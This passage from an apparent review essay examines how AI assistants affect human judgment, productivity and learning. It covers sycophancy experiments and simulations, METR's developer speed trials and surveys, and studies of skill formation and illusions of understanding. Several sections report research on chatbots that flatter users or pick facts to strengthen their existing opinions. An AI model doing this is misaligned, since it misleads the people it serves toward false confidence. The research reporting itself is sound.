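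Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default version left people worse off than they would have been alone. Unlike Wason's students, participants also couldn't propose their own sequences. This matters because the new rule was three even numbers. Somebody who guessed "goes up by two" could have proposed 1-3-5, heard "no" and dropped the guess. Klayman and Ha had pointed out that positive tests can refute this guess under such a rule. In the chatbot game, all the sequences followed the rule, so nobody saw one fail. A researcher who runs her own experiments is better protected than these participants were.

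It is also uncertain whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models play the guesser in Wason's game, with no user to please. The models often tested sets of numbers that fitted their own guesses, and the more they did so, the less often they found the rule. GPT-5.1 may have picked confirming sequences because of the same tendency, or because another regular sequence was a natural way to continue from 2-4-6. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes besides training on human approval. The cause matters little to a user, who sees the same sequences either way, but it matters to a developer because a model that no longer flattered people might still choose evidence badly.

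The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes and earned $1.10. The participants were members of the public with no stake in any rule. A scientist might be quicker to look for counterexamples, or slower to give up a theory she had defended for years, and we can't tell which from a number game.

### Longer conversations and warier users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to study conversations like Allan Brooks's. A user starts out undecided about a claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion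 she just stated, even if the reported information is false. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

Users hardly ever became convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial. They did in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate noticeably. Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true facts misled users less often, but it could still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, were also misled far less often, but some still were.

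This wary user was at greater risk from a chatbot that flattered her some of the time than from one that always did. If more than about half of the replies were sycophantic, she noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot. At lower levels she kept listening, because some of the replies were informative. She was also more vulnerable to the chatbot that told only the truth than to the one that made things up, probably because selected true facts show fewer signs of bias. The exact rates depend on numbers the researchers chose for convenience, but they report that the general pattern does not.

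*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this line of work with a model in which a belief can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. These models assume that the chatbot is agreeable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) instead derives its agreeableness from how people check answers. Suppose a chatbot is less reliable on some topic than its users think, and does better when it looks reliable. Because people mostly check answers that surprise them, the chatbot does better by staying close to what they already believe, where its errors are less likely to be found. If users checked every answer equally often, it would gain by exaggerating, because bold answers look like a sign of knowledge. On this account, Ines should look up some of the answers she expected as well as the ones she didn't, though checking them all equally would give the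 chatbot an incentive to exaggerate.

### Agreeable advice that still informs

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to one instructed to be more agreeable, or without any chatbot. The chatbots ran GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

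The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more agreeable version reduced the convergence, but it did not drive people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

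To explain this, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still pick up the information that comes with it. In the example with rules A and B, such a person would know how the chatbot picks its triples. Their data fit this explanation to some extent, because people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less.

The two experiments also differed in what people could learn. The chatbots in the decision study could supply facts about taxes and probability, and people's choices converged more when the chatbots stated more facts. In the number game, participants had little information beyond the two extra sequences. Ines's situation is much like working out a tax bill when she asks how to run a statistical test. It is closer to the number game when she asks for evidence about an unsettled theory of her own, because the assistant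 can't give her the answer and mainly determines which studies she sees.

By itself, a rise in confidence is also weak evidence of flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. People's confidence in their opinions rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the personas, so just talking a question through may make people surer. Participants did notice a difference in manner, rating the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47.

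### What weakens the effect

Warnings seem to change what people think of a chatbot more than what they conclude from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and rated it as less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but real people seem to gain less from a warning than the ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

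Instructing a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable too. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models with questions that took the user's view for granted. The instruction made Llama agree more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with the user more than they otherwise would have.

Changing the evidence that people see looks more promising. People often search for their own hypothesis, typing "caffeine health risks" when they want to know about caffeine's effects in general. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that prompting people to correct for this themselves did little. People changed their beliefs more readily when they used a search engine or chatbot that the researchers had built to return broader results. Similarly, the participant's guess had no influence on the random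 sequences in the number game. Ines could come close to this by asking for every lake with spring phosphorus measurements before she mentions her theory, then counting how many support it.

Another approach is to give the alternative its own name. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's game in which Tweney and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with two invented categories, DAX and MED. Players still tested mainly what they expected to be true, but they did so for two rules instead of one and succeeded much more often.

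Jhaveri and colleagues tried the same idea on language models, along with a prompt to propose a set that was the opposite of the previous one in some respect. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among five that answered directly, the prompt about opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but the two invented categories lowered it to 13%. To use the two-category version, Ines would write out the fertiliser theory as a separate hypothesis and ask the assistant which lakes would support each theory. However, the models in these tests worked alone, without a user who already hoped that one of the two theories was true.

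## Programmers who felt faster than they were

People can misjudge how fast they work, even though speed should be easier to judge than the truth of a theory, since anybody can look at a clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study of 16 experienced programmers, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed it had shortened them by about 20%. The models they used are now nearly two years old, and newer evidence points to a speed gain, but surveys still rely on people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

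### How the 2025 trial worked

Most earlier studies had found that AI helps programmers. Becker and colleagues cite two in which programmers finished 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial exercises such as writing a very basic web server, a task that resembles much of the models' training data. Other studies had found 14% to 51% more output in real jobs, measured in lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code. METR's trial instead timed real tasks that the developers had described before they knew whether they could use AI.

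The developers all contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and propose changes to. The average project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had worked on it for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went as follows:

1. The developer picked a real job, such as a bug to fix, that would take at most about two hours, and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.
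2. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted the change to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
4. The developer reported the time spent, including any corrections after the review.

The programmers who used AI mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

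On a plain average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But chance had also given AI the somewhat bigger tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the following formula:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. For tasks with the same forecast, exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in time when AI is allowed. The estimate was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

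Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The slowdown is not a firm finding about programmers in general. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on LessWrong, reanalysed the data assuming that effects vary between groups of people as much as they do in medical and economic trials. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, and repeat trials could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The gap between belief and measurement is better supported. Even at the end of METR's interval most favourable to AI, tasks took 2% longer with it, while the developers thought they had saved a fifth of their time.

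### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on ten. They warn that the sample is too small to prove any single one.

Three of the five likely causes concern how much the developers already knew and how large their projects were. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in saving code) thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought no agent could do better there. The developers also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd old case a particular line of code handled. In projects this large, the models also sometimes edited parts of the code unrelated to the task.

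Another likely cause is that the models were unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

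The remaining likely cause is over-optimism. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped.

The evidence didn't support several simpler explanations for the slowdown. The developers' AI models weren't outdated by the standards of early 2025. They rarely used AI on tasks where it was banned, with three cases in 54 recordings. An unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it.

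It is still unclear whether practice with the tools makes developers faster. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer seemed to have sped up by about 25%. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

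### Why they didn't notice

The developers knew how long their work took. When METR used the length of the screen recordings instead of their reported times, the slowdown on the same tasks was 25% rather than 24%. The developers could also tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse, and nobody did the same task both ways.

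The trial offers some clues to this mistake, though it was not designed to explain it. A few developers found the work easier with AI, and one admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. Others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they got something from it besides speed. People may well remember an hour of checking code as shorter than an hour of writing it if checking is less tiring.

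Ease can't fully explain the overestimate, though, because the economists and machine-learning specialists did none of the work and overestimated AI even more. Expectation probably played a large part. The developers initially expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after a few dozen hours of contrary experience they still estimated a 20% saving. They may also remember the three hours that AI saved on one unfamiliar job more easily than many small losses to prompting and checking, although METR did not test this.

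### A second trial, and people who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had moved on to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

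The minus signs mean less time, so these are speed-ups. METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.22 times as fast (1 divided by 0.82), and 4% less time means about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero change.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to people who cite the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That is fair, because METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the gain. But METR also thinks that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial probably understates the increase.

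The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were withholding some tasks from random assignment. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A third developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

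Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, eight of them would take 1.9 hours each and the other two would take half an hour each. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16.2, or by 19%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the study, the researchers would measure a cut from 16 hours to 15.2, or only 5%.

This argument is weakened by its reliance on developers' expectations. People hold back the tasks on which they *expect* AI to help, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt such expectations. They might also hold back a task just because working by hand has become unpleasant. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, gives METR some support. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks, 12% on those that developers had predicted would be much shorter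 with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative about where AI helps, and the missing tasks would probably have raised the average, though nobody can calculate by how much without data on them.

Timing tasks has also become harder, because developers often start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs, so they can't say how long the first task took. Some also told METR that they wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so the finished work was not always the same with AI as without it.

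### Speed and value in one working day

Even a perfect measurement of time wouldn't show how much the work was worth. For example, a programmer without AI might spend eight hours a day on core work worth one unit an hour, for a total of 8 units. With AI, she spends six hours on core work, which AI doesn't speed up, and produces 6 units. In the other two hours, she has an agent build some handy tools that are worth 3 units and would have taken her 18 hours by hand.

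Speed gain = (6 + 18) / 8 = 3

Value gain = (6 + 3) / 8 = 1.125, or about 1.13

The threefold speed gain is correct, but she doesn't do the work of three people. METR calls jobs like building her tools "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy.

A third measure of the gain is how much faster AI makes the tasks she did before she had it. By this measure the gain is 1, because her core work takes as long as ever. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. Here it is 1.13, which lies between 1 and 3. The lower limit holds because she could always have stuck to her old tasks. The upper limit holds because, if the tools had been worth more than 18 units, she would have done better to build them by hand years ago.

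Both limits assume that she chooses her tasks well. If she misjudges what the tools are worth, her speed gain looks the same and her value gain can fall below 1:

| What the tools are worth | Speed gain | Value gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 | 0.88 |
| 3 units | 3 | 1.13 |
| 18 units | 3 | 3 |

In the top row she would have done better to leave the agent alone.

METR found a case of this among its own staff. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members produced in January 2026, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The person with the highest factor usually kept more than two agents running at once. But when one staff member reviewed eight code changes, they found that about three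 and a half would not have been made without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the estimated time to make all eight by hand.

METR therefore treats the savings as a soft upper limit on the real gain. GPT-5 also tended to guess longer times than people did, and when several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. Self-reports therefore don't always give the highest estimate, though these staff worked at METR, which had published a study of how such estimates go wrong.

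### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. To measure value, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three questions.

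People seem to have understood that value and speed differ, as METR had hoped, although METR had expected an even wider gap between the two. The answers also depended on the wording. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say that they would have produced half the value in that month without AI, but the answers to those two questions were inconsistent.

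METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the 2025 result. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier mistake made their answers more accurate, which would mean that everyone else's were too high.

METR's most direct check was on the largest claims, which came from seven people who had put their value gain at ten or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described what their agents could do in ways that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as speed or quantity than as value. METR had too little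 information to judge the last two. These seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the typical respondent who reported a gain of 2, and METR does not find averages that high implausible.

The sample probably leans towards people with strong views on AI. Only about 2% of those invited by email responded, and most respondents were paid. METR also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. That is consistent with respondents believing the tools help them a lot, but the developers in the 2025 study also liked their tools, and some of them would have paid to keep using tools that slowed them down.

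Looking back, respondents also estimated a value gain of 1.3 for March 2025, around the time when the first trial's developers were taking longer with AI. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate could be right, but nobody measured the actual gain.

### Comparing one model with another

METR has since got around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, a script for further training a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

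Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI or switch to other work, such as building dashboards. The script's running time also measures success without relying on anyone's opinion. But the pilot covers only one task, and it is the easily scored kind that suits AI well. Nobody did the task without AI, so the result can't be compared with the 19% figure from 2025.

A better model may make less difference to everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who had Fable 5 for three days, lost it when a directive suspended access, and got it back in July 2026. Projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of these developers' proposed changes when the developers had access (interval −1.4 to +4.3). The difference was small partly because they used Fable 5 much less after it returned, naming it in 27% of their changes,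 compared with 82% before. Even for a change made with Fable 5, the estimated difference was only 2.7 points and could have been due to chance. Acceptance does not measure speed, however, since someone who finishes twice as many changes, or harder ones, could have the same share accepted as before.

Saving one person time can also create a backlog for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision.

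Counts of code are no more reliable than people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish. The increase in code could have been chance, but Kwa's calculation depends on there being no such padding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence from inside the company instead.

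### What remains of the 2025 result

The slowdown occurred during a few months of 2025, among programmers who knew their code unusually well and used models that developers have since replaced. Citing it as a fact about AI today would be wrong. The second trial, despite its faults, suggested a speedup, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

Better models don't help programmers judge how fast they would have worked without AI. If anything, that judgment gets worse as people stop working by hand. Still, METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. Surveys tend to report larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are also more recent and cover stronger models. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 40 percentage points from every self-report in 2026. A reported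 gain might be too high by that much or by much less, and readers can't tell which from the report alone.

Ines says that her lake paper took three months instead of six. The three months are on record, and the developers' reports of their own hours suggest that she can be trusted on them, but the six months are her guess at how long the paper would have taken without AI. She can base that guess on her earlier papers, but this one may have been easier, or she may have done analyses that she would once have skipped. She could get a better estimate on her next paper by listing the analyses in advance, including those she would hate to do by hand, and flipping a coin for each one to decide whether to use AI.

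## What people understand after AI has helped them

If Ines flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI for each analysis, she could measure how much time it saves her, but not how well she understands the analyses afterwards. For that, someone would have to question her without the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with programmers who had just worked with an unfamiliar library, a collection of reusable code. Those who had an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with about 65% for those without one.

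### Learning a code library with and without AI

The 52 participants all wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to each group and gave everyone up to 35 minutes for two exercises. The first was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The AI group had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could read their code and write both solutions in full.

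Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors in Trio code, reading it and understanding the concepts behind it. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010), with the largest gap on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. But 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, which fits the 50% and 65% in Anthropic's chart.

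The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it, so the averages may understate how much time AI saved.

Anyone judging the two groups by their finished code would therefore have ranked the AI group higher. Before AI, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out, a novice's essay usually read like a novice's work, so a teacher could judge the writer by the essay. Work done with AI reflects what the person and the model can do together. A test without the model estimates the person's own ability, which matters when someone has to notice the model's mistakes.

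Errors may explain part of the gap. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned how Trio works by fixing their own mistakes. Typing more code didn't seem to help, since people who retyped the assistant's code scored about as low as those who pasted it.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

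| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
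| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, though the 86% comes from only two people. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand over the coding, but doubts that AI saved no time. Half the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code, and the rest were 25% faster. Goedecke also argues that people who learn less per task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. A programmer who learns 75% as much per task would have to finish a third more tasks in the same time to learn the same amount overall. That requires cutting the time per task by a quarter,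 but the AI group as a whole cut it by only about 8%.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, because agents require less thought about what to ask, but the trial didn't test this. The quiz also came straight after the exercises, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember months later.

### Students who learned more with AI

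Learning with AI can also help people do better when they are later tested without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students randomly allowed to use AI, mainly GPT-4o, then scored 6.3 percentage points higher on a test without it than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.25 standard deviations on that test and 0.27 standard deviations a week later.

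The two trials gave people different reasons to use AI. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for every correct answer. The students with AI spent as long on the task as those without. They most often asked the chatbot to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% said they used it to draft text, so they used it much as the higher-scoring programmers did.

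The size of the gain varied. Students with low grades gained 0.40 standard deviations at first but almost nothing a week later. Students who had used AI also broke the test rules more often, which may have inflated their scores. In the four comparable experiments that Contractor and Reyes found, effects ranged from −0.19 to 0.42 standard deviations. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes another trial by Barcaui in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than students who used traditional methods.

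### Three illusions of understanding

People may also fail to notice what they haven't understood. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), Messeri and Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions and argue that better models won't remove them, because the illusions are mistaken beliefs scientists hold about their own knowledge. More convincing models could even strengthen the illusions.

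The **illusion of explanatory depth** is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. For example, a scientist might build a model that predicts algal blooms with 97% accuracy from the date and the water temperature, and conclude that she knows why they happen, even though she has learned nothing about the role of phosphorus.

Researchers have tested this illusion more than the other two, with mixed results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used GPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got about 17. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. A second study of 452 people, which included a group without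 AI and paid participants for accurate estimates, found the same pattern. However, participants were estimating the score they had achieved with AI, and they could have overestimated it while knowing that the chatbot did the reasoning.

The two learning trials come closer, since they compared what people thought they had learned with how they did alone. Neither found that AI inflated people's sense of what they knew. The programmers with AI correctly reported learning less than the others did. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI but rated their knowledge no higher, so if anything they underestimated the benefit. These results are evidence against a general rule that AI makes people overestimate their understanding, although people who played the number game with a chatbot did grow more confident in wrong answers.

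Some studies measure only how well people think they understand something. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts that explain how an AI system reaches its decisions. Adding text written by a language model raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.47 standard deviations. The text may have improved their understanding, but self-ratings can't distinguish that from an illusion of understanding.

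The **illusion of exploratory breadth** is researchers' belief that they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can help to test. Messeri and Crockett compare this with social scientists' move to online studies, which led them to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. Similarly, an assistant that is good at analysing existing lake data could lead Ines to forget about hypotheses that require a boat and a sediment corer. Counting the topics of published papers can show whether a field is narrowing, but not whether its members have noticed, which nobody appears to have tested directly.

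The **illusion of objectivity** is the belief that an AI system has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's. A social scientist might have a language model answer a survey in place of people and treat its answers as those of the whole population, though they reflect its training data and its developers' choices. The closest tests are experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, in which people rated chatbots as objective or unbiased when the chatbots took their side. But those people were discussing quarrels and politics rather than judging research data.

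### Drafting as a way of thinking

A researcher who lets AI write the first draft may lose a chance to find out what she thinks. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes starting to write the aims of a research project and discovering that a seemingly solid argument doesn't work. One theory is that much of what people understand is implicit, and that writing turns it into definite statements they can compare and correct. In experiments over several decades, students have learned more by writing about material than by just studying it.

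The benefit of writing may come from putting thoughts into words, whether or not anybody writes them down. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the ideas behind their Nobel Prize-winning work during long walks together. A researcher who explains her argument to a chatbot and answers its questions could gain the same benefit. Contractor and Reyes's results give this some support. With AI, their students spent 10% less time drafting, read and searched more, and learned more. But the students were learning established facts, and most still wrote their own essays.

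How much Ines understands afterwards depends largely on how the chatbot responds to a gap in her argument. A colleague might ask her how she knows that the phosphorus came from the lake bed. A sycophantic chatbot might praise the idea, or supply the missing step so smoothly that she never notices she lacked it.

Working alone before using AI may help. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment in which people who came up with their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later task without it. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers likewise interpret their results before reading the AI's interpretation, because those who read the AI's first skip the work of forming their own and may stay anchored to it. They concede that usually nobody can check which came first, but it is possible to check whether a paper's authors can defend their interpretation without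 AI.

A common compromise is to let AI handle the pointless struggle and keep the useful struggle for oneself. Requarth doubts that people can tell which is which. A writer may be stuck on a paragraph because she is tired, can't find a word or has a flaw in her reasoning, and all three feel the same. Students also tend to think they learn more from polished lectures than from active participation, when the reverse is true. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) warns that the features people rate highly in an AI tutor may reduce learning. But enjoyment doesn't reliably indicate less learning, since Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed the task more and learned more with AI.

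Requarth would therefore protect the training period, including first papers, first grants and qualifying exams. Requarth's faculty voted to ban AI from thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing it couldn't enforce the ban. Shen and Tamkin had the same problem in their first pilot study, where 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

### The lack of tests on working researchers

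Almost none of this evidence comes from scientists doing their own research. The largest randomised trial on working researchers, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), didn't measure understanding. It covered 31,020 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from early 2024. Researchers received AI-written feedback by email on about half of them. Those researchers posted 12.55% more revisions within a month than the control group, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. They also used AI somewhat more in later papers. The feedback could have taught them something about their own work, but nobody asked them to explain it.

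Requarth thinks a proper study is nearly impossible, because nobody could randomly assign established scientists to write their grant proposals with or without AI for a decade. A smaller trial looks feasible. Ines could flip a coin to decide which analyses to do with AI, and a month later a colleague who doesn't know how the coin landed could question her about each one.

### Relying on a tool without understanding it

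It may not matter that people understand less of what AI does for them, just as it seldom matters with their other tools. Messeri and Crockett agree that a community can know far more by dividing the work. They consider the risk low when a researcher uses AI for routine emails or for code she could have written herself. Someone who needs one working timer and will never use Trio again loses little by not learning it.

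This argument is strongest when somebody has tested the tool independently, or when a computer can check each answer, as with proofs that no person has understood. It is weaker when only the user checks the answers. Shen and Tamkin's participants with AI fell furthest behind on finding errors, the skill they would need to notice that the assistant's code was wrong. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the loss matters less as they improve, but a researcher still needs a way to know how often her tool fails on her kind of problem.

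Some steps also matter to a paper's argument. Ines needs to know how her statistical model separates phosphorus in the lake bed from fertiliser, because her conclusion depends on it, but she doesn't need to know how her software fits the model. She should be able to tell a reviewer, without consulting the chatbot, which measurements would have changed her mind.

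## Research proposals written with and without AI

Reviewers often have to judge research before anyone has done it. If Ines applied for money to sample more lakes, they would guess from a few pages whether the sampling would work and whether the results would matter. In several studies, reviewers have compared proposals written with and without AI. In one of these, the AI ideas were rated higher as proposals, but not after researchers had carried the ideas out.

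### Ideas that looked more novel

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers $300 each to write up one new idea in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as making language models less biased or more factual. All the ideas were about prompting, or changing a model's instructions rather than the model itself, so that someone could later test them cheaply.

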